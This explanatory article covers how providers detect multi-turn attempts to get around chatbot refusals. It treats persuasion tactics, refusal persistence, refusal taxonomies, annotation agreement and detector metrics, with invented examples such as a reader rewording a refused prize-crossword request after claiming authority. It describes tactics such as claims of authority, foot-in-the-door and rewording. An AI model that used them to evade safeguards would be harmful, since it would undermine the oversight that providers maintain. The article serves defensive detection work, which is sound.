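# Detecting persuasion tactics and repeated attempts to get around refusals in chatbot conversations

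## What a conversation-level detector sees that a message filter misses

A conversation-level detector is a program that scores the exchange between a person and a chatbot so far, not just the latest message, for signs that the person wants something the provider's policy disallows. Providers use these detectors because people sometimes spread a disallowed request over several messages. Some ask, are refused, give a reason why the rule should not apply to them, and ask again in other words. A reviewer who read the exchange from the start would probably notice this, but one who saw only the last message might find nothing odd in it.

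A turn is one message from the user or the chatbot. A thread is one conversation as the service stores it. For instance, OpenAI's developer documentation describes a conversation object that holds messages and the model's calls to outside tools. The object has its own lasting identifier, and a developer can keep using it across sessions and devices.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse, and what a filter adds

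A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, and chatbots refuse mainly because their developers trained them to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method, which trains the model to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works well enough for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use questions, whose answers would help both an honest student and a saboteur.

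OpenAI changed its training rewards for GPT-5. According to the post that accompanied the paper, training now penalises replies that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and scores the remaining replies by how helpful they are. A refusal that gives reasons and offers a safe alternative also earns credit. More refusals are therefore likely to be partial, which makes conversations harder to interpret, because the user's next message may be a second attempt to get what the chatbot withheld or a legitimate follow-up to what it supplied.

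A message filter is a separate program that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls these filters classifiers and lists them as a layer separate from the model's training. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of violation. Anthropic trained one set, its Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing chemical-weapons agents. Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that obtained disallowed content from 86% to 4.4%.

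The message filter is therefore a serious baseline, but it is limited by what it examines. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that in that first system, one classifier examined the incoming prompt and another examined the reply, but neither examined the two together.

### A crossword answer, asked for three times

Suppose a newspaper runs a prize crossword and a chatbot for its readers, and its policy forbids giving out answers before the competition closes. A reader copies out the clue to 14 across, which describes a wading bird in five letters, and asks for the answer. The chatbot declines. The reader writes that she edits the puzzle page, and the chatbot declines again. She then asks which wading birds have five-letter names.

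| Turn | Filter on user messages | Filter on replies | Conversation-level detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A request for a prize answer | Nothing to read | A request for a prize answer |
| 2. Refusal | Nothing to read | A harmless reply | A request that the chatbot declined |
| 3. Claim of authority | A remark about someone's job | Nothing to read | A reason offered straight after a refusal |
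| 4. Second refusal | Nothing to read | A harmless reply | Two refusals of one request |
| 5. Reworded request | A question about birds | Nothing to read | The declined request in new words |

The filter on user messages can catch turn 1, where the request is explicit, but the chatbot already refused that request. Turn 5 is harder to catch because any birdwatcher might send the same message, and a filter that reads only that message cannot flag the reader without also flagging birdwatchers.

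Better training cannot fix a message filter's errors when the evidence of harm is in an earlier round that the filter doesn't read. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test set of dialogues about images, contains pairs of dialogues that differ only in their first round, where the user states a harmful purpose in one version and a harmless purpose in the other. A filter that reads only the last round receives the same input for both, so it gives both the same verdict and must be wrong about one of them.

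Pairs written for a test don't show how often ordinary conversations depend on what came before. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) took 180 English conversations and had a model answer the last user message twice, once with the full conversation and once without the earlier turns. A second model then judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. They did in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%), and in 14.4% of cases the difference involved a refusal or a request for clarification. When the answering model received a summary of the earlier turns, of at most 160 words, the 44.7% figure fell only to 30.8%, so a detector that works from summaries may miss context that matters. The study is small, no human checked the second model's judgments, and the sample covers everyday chat and excludes dangerous topics.

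By contrast, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, models given a reduced history often did about as well as models given all of it, partly because many follow-up messages carry enough instruction to stand alone. Both findings can be true, since two answers may differ and still be equally good. For a detector, it matters more which part of the history is removed. The paper's experiments removed the chatbot's own earlier replies, among other things. Without those replies, a chatbot may answer the bird question just as well, but a detector would miss both refusals and lose much of the reason to treat turn 5 as a repeat.

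Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, a design between the message filter and the detector. It reads the chatbot's reply as it is generated, along with the preceding conversation. If the chatbot did answer turn 5, a filter on replies would receive only the name of a bird, while the exchange classifier would also receive the earlier turns in which the chatbot had twice withheld that name. Anthropic asked testers to break both systems, and they found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at about half the rate per query. But they found only two in the exchange classifier and thirteen in the other system, and if the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four.

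Real products also blur the contrast. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), several moderation models already in service take the conversation as input, among them Meta's Llama Guard and the open-weight Qwen3Guard. They do not all make equal use of it. On a set of conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.695 and Qwen3Guard 0.997. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

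Even a good detector usually reads one thread at a time. If the reader had asked her bird question in a new thread, the detector would have had only that question to judge, just like the message filter. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem in conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI's remedy is to keep a short factual note on earlier safety-relevant context for a limited time, so that the chatbot can use it in a later thread. Detection also depends on who has access to the conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of illustrated stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several requests, points out that only a provider with the full session can monitor it as it happens. A platform that receives the finished story has to judge it afterwards.

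### Notation

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, write a conversation as

C = (x1, x2, ..., xT)

where T is the number of turns. Each turn xt = (rt, ut) pairs a role rt, either user or assistant, with a text ut. The crossword conversation has T = 5, and the role is "user" at turns 1, 3 and 5.

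The detector outputs p(C), its estimate of the probability that the conversation is harmful given everything in it, and flags the conversation when

p(C) ≥ τ

A message filter's score depends on a single message, xt. To follow a conversation live, the conversation-level detector recomputes its score after every turn from the turns so far, which gives a series p1, p2, ..., pT. The operator sets the threshold τ between 0 and 1.

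Suppose the crossword series runs 0.15, 0.15, 0.40, 0.45, 0.80 (these numbers are invented). At a threshold of 0.70, the detector flags the conversation at turn 5. At 0.35, it flags the conversation at turn 3, before the user sends the reworded request, but it will also flag many real puzzle editors who mention their job after a refusal. Harmless conversations like theirs that are similar in form to harmful ones are called hard negatives.

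### Tactic, intention, attempt, success

What "harmful" means in p(C) depends on the labels used to train the detector. An operator may want the detector to find a persuasion tactic, an intention, an attempt or a success, and the crossword conversation gets a different label for each.

A persuasion tactic is a recognisable way of making a request more acceptable without changing what the user asks for. Turn 3 contains one, a claim of authority. This label depends only on the text, so it applies even if the reader really does edit the puzzle page.

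Her intention isn't in the text, so raters have to infer it. She may be cheating or checking proofs, or she may have given up on the prize and become curious about birds. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people label 2,177 dialogues turn by turn for signs of attack intent, and told them the attacker's objective at the outset. Knowing the objective probably makes the labels more consistent, but it also lets a rater see attack intent in an innocent opening turn, where a detector that doesn't know how the conversation ends has no evidence of it.

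The scoring guide in *TRACE* (2026) ties intention more closely to the transcript. A conversation scores at least 3 once its turns together show a harmful direction more clearly than any single turn does. It scores 4 only if a natural, helpful answer to the current turn would itself be harmful. A rater who judged harm by the crossword policy might give a 3 after the remark about the job, and would have to give a 4 after the bird question, because the natural answer includes the prize word.

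An attempt is an effort to obtain disallowed content. If we judge by conduct alone, the reader made one at turn 1 and another at turn 5. Hu and colleagues instead describe an attempt as malicious intent present at some point in the conversation. On that reading, if the reader had never heard of the rule when she first asked, her first request was not an attempt.

A success requires a harmful output, meaning a chatbot reply that a stated rater judges to contain what the policy in force disallows. After five turns, the crossword conversation has no harmful output. If the chatbot names the heron in the sixth turn, the conversation becomes a success, even if the reader is the editor, as long as the policy makes no exception for her. The number of successes also depends on the rater's cut-off. Kuo and colleagues asked a model to rate replies from 10 (benign) to 1 (severely harmful) and counted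 an attack as successful only at a score of 1. With a looser cut-off, more of the same replies would have counted as successes.

Some systems assess the user's request and the model's reply separately. *THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, uses the conversation history to judge whether there is malicious intent, then assesses the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs on live traffic, in which the model that has just replied also fills in a short report on the conversation. The report states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind it is and how urgent. It records separately whether Claude refused, so a reviewer can tell a failed attempt from one that may have succeeded.

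Many datasets have only one label, and Hu and colleagues warn that it marks attempts in some datasets and only successes in others. In their own training data, they labeled a conversation a jailbreak if any chatbot turn contained harmful content that the user had obtained by manipulation. The crossword conversation, with two refusals and no answer, counts as safe under that rule. Hu and colleagues also remove the final chatbot reply before the detector scores a conversation, so if the disallowed content appeared only in that reply, the detector has to predict it from the earlier turns.

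### Four measures of a detector

Hu and colleagues tested their detector, which encodes each turn separately and then relates the turns to one another, on 14,038 conversations. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Safe | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |
| Total | 5,622 | 8,416 | 14,038 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, 5,391 of 5,856, or 92.1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 5,391 of 5,622, or 95.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags, 231 of 8,182, or 2.8%. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, 41.7% in this test. Recall is calculated only from harmful conversations and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so the mix of the two does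 not affect either measure. Precision depends on both kinds, and it falls when harmful conversations are rare, as they are on a live service.

All four measures require knowing which conversations were truly harmful. Nobody knows this for live traffic, and published figures often measure something slightly different. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on one Claude model flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic. Because this is a share of all traffic, harmful and harmless, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, but recall can't be calculated from it.

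Tests on synthetic data have the opposite problem, because the labels are known but the traffic is artificial. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, then tested it on hundreds of generated prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. For all three figures to hold, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, a share no real service would have. Anthropic found that on live traffic the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless.

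## Persuasion tactics in user messages and how they are identified

The crossword reader left her request unchanged but gave the chatbot a reason to grant it, writing that she edits the puzzle page. Honest people often give such reasons. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) treat persuasion as any attempt to influence someone's beliefs or behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. This definition suits a detector because a rater can label the attempt without knowing how the chatbot responded.

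In 1967, Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt listed 16 strategies for gaining compliance. Robert Cialdini followed in 1984 with six principles of influence, which are reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) builds on both lists to label conversations in which one person asks another for a donation. In January 2024, Zeng, Lin and colleagues drew 40 techniques from social science and grouped them into 13 strategies. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) uses the same 40 techniques but groups them into 15 strategies.

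### Six kinds of tactic

These lists mostly group tactics by how they are supposed to influence a listener, for instance through emotion or obligation. A detector has only the text, so it makes more sense to group tactics by the wording a rater can point to.

The table does this for the 40 techniques, whose names come from *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the closest of the 25 labels in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), which adapted them from a scheme for news articles. Some placements are debatable.

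| Kind | Techniques on the list of 40 | Closest labels from the news scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the user | Authority endorsement, expert endorsement, non-expert testimonial, misrepresentation | Appeal to authority |
| Claims about purpose | None | None |
| Pressure | Time pressure, supply scarcity, negative emotional appeal, threats, social punishment, discouragement, exploiting weakness | Appeal to time, appeal to pity, appeal to fear |
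| Relationship | Complimenting, reciprocity, favour, compensation, negotiation, alliance building, shared values, relationship leverage, loyalty appeals, encouragement, affirmation, positive emotional appeal, false promises, creating dependency | None |
| Argument | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal, social proof, injunctive norm, reflective thinking, storytelling, framing, anchoring, priming, confirmation bias, false information, rumours | Appeal to popularity, appeal to values, false equivalence and other simplifications |
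| Escalation | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, public commitment | None |

Neither column has an entry for purpose. Politicians and fundraisers seldom have to explain why they want an answer, but chatbot users often do, so an operator has to write that label from scratch.

Raters can identify a claim about the user by a first-person statement of a role, credential or permission. Piskorski and colleagues count citing oneself as an appeal to authority, but only if the wording uses that authority to persuade rather than just to give a source. By that rule, the reader who mentions her job to get a prize answer is using the tactic, but a teacher who mentions his job so that the chatbot will write its explanation for ten-year-olds is not. Raters will find many sentences that could be either, and they can't tell from the text whether the claim is true.

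Claims about purpose state what the answer is for, such as a study or a novel. Honest users include them because they can help the chatbot give a better answer. These claims are difficult to label because a purpose sometimes changes the request. A novelist whose character solves crosswords may be happy with an invented clue, which the newspaper's policy allows. If she still wants the answer to 14 across, the novel hasn't changed her request and the label applies. A rater must therefore compare what the user would receive with and without the stated purpose.

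Pressure includes urgency, where the cue is a deadline, and guilt, where the cue is a remark about who will suffer or be blamed if the chatbot declines. Many deadlines are real, and so is much of the distress. Guilt is especially hard to label because it may come from a message's tone rather than any one phrase. Petrova and colleagues had three language models label the same 10,600 messages from people asking for donations. The models labeled guilt in 104, 35 and 36 conversations, and all three agreed on only 16.

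Researchers disagree on how to classify appeals to guilt. Petrova and colleagues group them with norms and values, because they work through moral obligation. Piskorski and colleagues include them in appeal to pity, which they class as a distraction. An operator who pools training data from several projects has to reconcile these differences first, or the classifier will learn contradictory categories.

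In the relationship group, the cue is praise for the chatbot, or a mention of a favour done or offered. Most of this is ordinary politeness. Its position in the conversation helps a little in telling the two apart, since thanks after a useful answer respond to that answer, while praise just before a request may be meant to make the chatbot more willing to comply. But polite people also open with compliments. To handle this, Petrova and colleagues added nine labels for conversation management, such as greetings and acknowledgements, and their main model assigned 44% of messages to them. Without labels like these, raters may treat every "thank you" as a tactic.

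Arguments are the most ordinary of the six tactics. The cue is a reason, figure or comparison that supports granting the request. Poungpeth and colleagues found an appeal to logic in 22.6% of 372 Reddit comments replying to everyday questions. A detector needs to separate arguments about the topic from arguments for setting a rule aside, and the two can look much alike. The user may also be right. If the newspaper has already printed the solution, the rule no longer serves its purpose, and the chatbot is working properly if it then grants the request.

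In escalation, which psychologists call foot-in-the-door, a persuader gets agreement to a small request and then asks for somewhat more each time. A rater needs to see the sequence of messages because no single message shows the escalation. Honest learners also ask for more as they go. A beginner might ask what a cryptic clue is, then how anagrams work, then for help with a difficult puzzle. These requests don't count as escalation under the newspaper's policy because none comes closer to a prize answer. Training examples of foot-in-the-door are also scarce. Petrova and colleagues paired 5,387 messages that had a persuasion label with the listener's next reply, and 41 of those messages were labeled foot-in-the-door.

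### Writing the guide and choosing the unit

To label messages consistently, people need a guide that defines each tactic, lists its typical cues and gives rules for borderline cases. Petrova and colleagues started with 45 candidate strategies and tried them on real conversations. Some were too hard to tell apart, such as appeals to morals and appeals to values, so the researchers merged and refined the list to 41.

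Examples in a labeling guide can lead to inconsistent labels if they don't fit the definitions. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion between AI agents, human annotators checked labels from an automated scorer. The examples in the scorer's instructions were somewhat broader than the definitions. The scorer tended to follow the examples, while the annotators, who received both, tended to follow the definitions. This difference caused much of the disagreement over three of the techniques.

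The guide must also specify how much text each label covers. Piskorski and colleagues label phrases that range from one word to more than a sentence. Petrova and colleagues label one message at a time but show the model up to five earlier ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate each of 4,790 whole conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies.

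A project can use more than one unit of labelling. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyses logs from real ChatGPT users, assigns topics to conversations but judges in each message whether people and the chatbot treat the chatbot as human. For persuasion tactics, the message is probably the best default, because it is what the user composed and sent, and a detector that rescores after every turn can use the label immediately. Labelling phrases takes more work but shows a reviewer exactly which words led to an alert. Escalation has to be labelled at the level of the conversation.

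### One message, labelled in full

Suppose a library has a chatbot that renews loans, and a user sends this message:

> You were so helpful last week. I teach at the school next door, and my class starts in ten minutes. Nobody has reserved the atlas, so could you renew it for our lesson on rivers?

A rater working with the six kinds might label it as follows.

| Words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
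| You were so helpful last week | Relationship: flattery | The praise comes before a request and does not respond to help just given |
| I teach at the school next door | Claim about the user: authority | The user offers a role as grounds for the renewal |
| my class starts in ten minutes | Pressure: urgency | The user gives a deadline |
| Nobody has reserved the atlas | Argument: evidence | The user gives a fact that supports the request |
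| could you renew it | No tactic | This is the request |
| for our lesson on rivers | Claim about purpose | The user says what the atlas is for |

The message as a whole contains five of the six kinds. The rater can't judge escalation without the earlier messages, and should record it as unknown rather than absent. Another rater might reasonably call the opening sentence a greeting, or decide that the remark about the school only explains the deadline. The request itself probably doesn't break a library's rules.

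### Two annotators and a measure of agreement

Reasonable raters differ, so projects usually have at least two people label the same text independently. Piskorski and colleagues used teams of native speakers with experience of such work, trained them in live sessions and gave each document to two annotators. A curator for each language then checked the labels against the guide and corrected them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a third annotator decided whenever the first two disagreed.

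The percentage of labels on which two people agree can mislead when a tactic is rare, because both will answer "absent" nearly every time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement. De is the disagreement we would expect if all the labels were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives figures that show the correction at work. Two annotators checked 75 items for social proof, the suggestion that many other people make the same choice. They agreed on 98.7% of the items, which is 74 of 75, and alpha was 0.851. Those figures imply that both found social proof in three items and only one of them found it in a fourth. So 7 of their 150 individual labels were "present" and 143 were "absent", which gives

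Do = 1/75 = 0.0133

De = (2 × 7 × 143) / (150 × 149) = 0.0896

α = 1 − 0.0133/0.0896 = 0.851

With so few positive labels, chance alone would produce agreement on about 91% of items. The result is also fragile, because if one annotator had missed one of the three shared items, alpha would have dropped to about 0.66, even though the annotators would still have agreed on 97.3% of items. An operator who wants a reliable alpha for a rare tactic therefore needs a sample with enough cases of it, and even a large sample may have too few.

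Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with rating scales, where a large disagreement counts for more than a small one. Pauli and colleagues asked three people which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. Over 2,697 pairs of texts, alpha was 0.61. The task was fairly easy because the annotators didn't have to name any tactics, and they had degrees in the arts or humanities. The figure may also be slightly inflated, since the researchers discarded and redid batches in which two annotators agreed too little.

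Naming the tactic is harder. Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 75% of the persuasion labels they checked, but kappa was only 0.19. This implies that they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) also found low agreement on rhetorical strategies in conversations and attributes it to the subjectivity of the task.

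Subjectivity is surely part of the problem, but the annotation guide matters too. The annotators in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did much better with a few narrowly defined labels.

### Handing the work to a program

Once the human labels are good enough, an operator can automate the labelling in two common ways. One is to train a classifier on the labelled messages, which requires a reasonable number of examples of every tactic. The other is to give a general language model the definitions of the tactics and ask it to choose which one fits a message.

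Petrova and colleagues gave a model each message, up to five earlier ones, and the full list of categories and strategies with definitions. The model first picked a category and then a strategy within it. An expert reviewed 100 of the labels and accepted 84. The expert saw each label before judging it, so agreement might have been lower if the expert had labeled the messages without seeing the model's choices.

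The three models that labeled the messages agreed well on whether a message contained any persuasion, with kappa between 0.66 and 0.75. When they had to name the tactic, kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.54, and all three chose the same label for only 34.1% of messages. A detector is therefore probably more reliable at flagging persuasion than at naming the tactic, although the flag alone is less informative.

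### Accuracy in news text and political debate

Persuasion detection has been tested longest on news text, where research teams have competed on shared test sets since 2019. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques. The classifier averaged a macro-F1 of 23.7 and a micro-F1 of 41.8 out of 100 across nine languages, three of which were not in its training data.

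F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall apply to technique labels, not to harmful conversations, and F1 is high only if both are.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before computing a single score, so common techniques affect the score more. Suppose 100 sentences contain loaded language, and a classifier finds 60 of them and wrongly applies the label to 40 others. Its F1 for loaded language is 0.60. Another 5 sentences contain an appeal to time, and the classifier misses all 5 and wrongly applies that label to 5 others, for an F1 of 0. The macro-F1 is then 0.30, but the micro-F1 is 0.57.

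The gap between 23.7 and 41.8 therefore suggests that the journalists' classifier is much weaker on rare techniques. If precision and recall were equal, even a micro-F1 of 41.8 would mean that nearly three in five of its labels were wrong and that it missed nearly three in five of the true ones. That may be good enough for a journalist who judges the highlighted sentences herself, but when a detector adds such labels to a risk score, no one checks them for errors.

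We can look at individual techniques using the corpus Piskorski and colleagues published in 2026. It contains 222 documents with 7,412 labelled passages, from parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and from Russian social media. Classifiers trained separately for each language reached a macro-F1 of 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, where the training set was much smaller. The next table gives F1 scores for the four techniques closest to what a chatbot operator would look for, with loaded language for comparison. The number of test sentences containing each technique is in brackets.

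| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 0 (6) | 0.61 (12) | 0 (4) |
| Appeal to pity, including guilt | 0 (8) | 0.29 (8) | 0 (13) |
| Appeal to time | 0 (1) | 0.33 (8) | 0 (3) |
| Repetition | 0.17 (16) | 0.21 (45) | 0 (3) |
| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) | 0.17 (63) |

With so few test sentences, one lucky or unlucky guess can change a score a lot, so neither the 0.61 nor the zeros are very reliable. The pattern is more likely due to scarce training data than to anything about the languages. The Polish training set had 71 sentences with an appeal to authority, while the Bulgarian one had 35.

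The labels don't fit chatbot conversations neatly either. A parliamentary speaker who appeals to time is claiming that the moment to act has come, while a chatbot user might say they need an answer by six o'clock. Repetition in a speech means a recurring word or image, not a request made again after a refusal.

Language models given no training examples did no better on the same corpus. Piskorski and colleagues asked five of them to sort sentences into just six broad strategies, and micro-F1 ranged from about 0.25 to 0.40. The models were small or mid-sized and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better.

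Programs do better when they only have to decide whether a text is persuasive at all. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on this task, using equal numbers of persuasive and non-persuasive texts. When a language model had written the persuasive texts freely, F1 was often above 0.9 in the five languages other than English. Scores were about 20% lower on average for texts with subtle persuasion than for the human-written originals, so results on blatant examples will overstate how well a detector does on ordinary messages.

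### What is missing for chatbot messages

No published study appears to measure how accurately people or programs label persuasion tactics in real users' messages to chatbots. The donation conversations are the closest in form, but they are between two people, one of whom has the job of persuading the other.

Poungpeth and colleagues labelled persuasion techniques in the chatbot's side of simulated conversations rather than the user's. After two experts had discussed their disagreements over 53 replies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.847 when all techniques were pooled, but only 0.597 when each technique counted equally. The best model could name up to three techniques per reply, and 58.3% of those it named matched a label from at least one expert.

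*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sorts people's messages to a chatbot by tone, as collaborative or directive, rather than by persuasion tactic. Three annotators agreed only moderately on 100 such messages. A classifier's agreement with their consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.40, depending on what the person was trying to make. Choosing among dozens of tactics is unlikely to be easier than this two-way choice about tone in single messages. An operator who wants to use tactic labels should therefore have people label a sample of the service's own traffic and test its classifier against those labels.

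### From tactic to intention

Even perfect labels would reveal little about intention, because honest people often use persuasion too. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in 63.4% of the Reddit comments, most of which gave advice to strangers. Piskorski and colleagues found one in about half of all sentences in the parliamentary debates. The labels also predict outcomes poorly. When Petrova and colleagues used only the categories of persuasion in a conversation to predict whether the listener would donate, the AUROC was 0.58, little better than chance.

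Detecting a persuasion tactic is different from detecting a lie, and claims of authority show this most clearly. Piskorski and colleagues deliberately give the same label to valid and invalid authorities. The text alone may not distinguish the two, because a newspaper's real puzzle editor and an impostor can send its chatbot the same sentence. The label records only that someone claimed authority, so a detector that treats it as evidence of lying adds an assumption.

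A claim of authority should raise suspicion only if dishonest users make it at a higher rate than honest users who ask for the same thing. In another invented example, 100 readers ask for a prize answer before the competition closes, of whom 90 want to cheat and 10 work on the puzzle page. If 45 of the cheats and 9 of the staff say that they work there, 45 of the 54 people who make the claim are cheats, or 83%. That is less than the 90% among everyone who asked, so a reader who makes the claim is slightly less likely to be cheating, even though most who make it are lying. The share falls because staff make the claim at a higher rate (9 in 10) than cheats do (1 in 2).

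Another reason to consider the request is that people also use these tactics when asking for harmless things. If a reader says that she edits the puzzle page and then asks how to spell "heron", there is nothing to cheat at, so her claim has no bearing on harm, even if cheats often make the same claim elsewhere. Similarly, the library message uses five kinds of tactic but only asks to renew an atlas. A detector that only counted tactics would score that message above a blunt request for the answer to 14 across, which contains none. A detector should record each tactic together with what the user is asking for, and give the tactic weight only where the policy restricts that content.

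If the newspaper's policy makes no exception for staff, the detector can ignore the user's intention. If there is an exception, the newspaper can check whether the request came from a staff account, since a closer reading of the message won't show whether the exception applies.

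## Recognising a repeated request after a refusal

Refusal persistence means asking again for what the chatbot refused, in the same or different words. To recognise it, a detector must identify whether a reply was a refusal, record what was refused, and compare each later user message with that record. It then labels what changed and updates a few counts. A mistake in identifying a refusal affects every later step, so an operator should first check how well the detector does this.

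### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 such phrases on 200 replies from 32 models, which two people had also labelled. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

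Phrase lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%, so a list that relied on "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all refusals by the newer models.

Li and colleagues propose a three-layer taxonomy of refusals based on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words in context. The first layer is whether the reply contains all, part or none of what the user asked for. Coders read the whole reply and ignore any statement about whether it will help, because some replies start with a refusal and then answer the request, while others start by agreeing and then don't answer it. If the reply contains nothing the user asked for, coders also label the reason given (second layer) and the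 wording of the refusal, including any alternative offered (third layer).

Suppose a tenant asks a letting agency's chatbot to write a letter about a deposit. The agency's policy forbids the chatbot from writing these letters and leaves them to its advisers. The table applies the taxonomy to six possible replies.

| The chatbot's reply | Label in the taxonomy | What a detector should record |
|---|---|---|
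| Declines without a reason | Non-compliance, bare | Letter refused |
| Declines because its rules leave deposits to advisers | Non-compliance, policy-based | Letter refused under a rule |
| Reports that it can't open the lease she attached | Non-compliance, capacity-based | A technical obstacle, after which a second try is normal |
| Declines and offers to explain what such a letter should cover | Non-compliance with an alternative offer | Letter refused, explanation offered |
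| Explains what such a letter should cover, but doesn't write it | Non-compliance with an executed alternative | Letter refused, explanation supplied |
| Writes the opening but withholds the demand for money | Partial compliance | Demand refused, opening supplied |

The first layer does not quite match the definition of a refusal used here. A reply cut off by a length limit is partial compliance, but the chatbot hasn't declined anything. The detector should count a partial answer as a refusal only if the chatbot declined to give the rest.

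Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partly in 4% and not at all in 77%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request before the model replied. The taxonomy doesn't cover those blocks, but a detector should treat them as refusals because the user still got no answer. Of the refusals the models wrote themselves, 55% offered an alternative and 39% supplied one, so the user's next message may just be accepting the offer.

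People find partial refusals hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97.21% of full refusals but on only 48.57% of partial ones. Li and colleagues report perfect agreement on the first layer for 100 replies, but the coders were two of the paper's authors, and 77 of the replies were clear non-compliance.

Written rules for what counts as a refusal help, but they differ between researchers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the details that would make it usable. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the same reply is partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted. A detector can avoid much of this disagreement by recording which content the chatbot withheld, however the reply is labelled.

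An operator can detect refusals with a trained classifier or a general language model instead of matching phrases, as for persuasion tactics. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that publicly available classifiers are trained on generic data and may not recognise how a particular application refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they cover only replies on which the human annotators agreed. Li and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, chose the right first-layer label for 95 of 100 replies.

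A detector that mistakes compliance for a refusal starts counting repeats too early, so it may treat an ordinary question about a useful answer as a second attempt. If it misses a real refusal, it also misses the first repeat. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one author labelled 100 replies, most of them chosen because automated judges were likely to get them wrong. The two judges agreed with each other but not with the author on eight replies, and in seven of those they labelled as a refusal what the author read as compliance.

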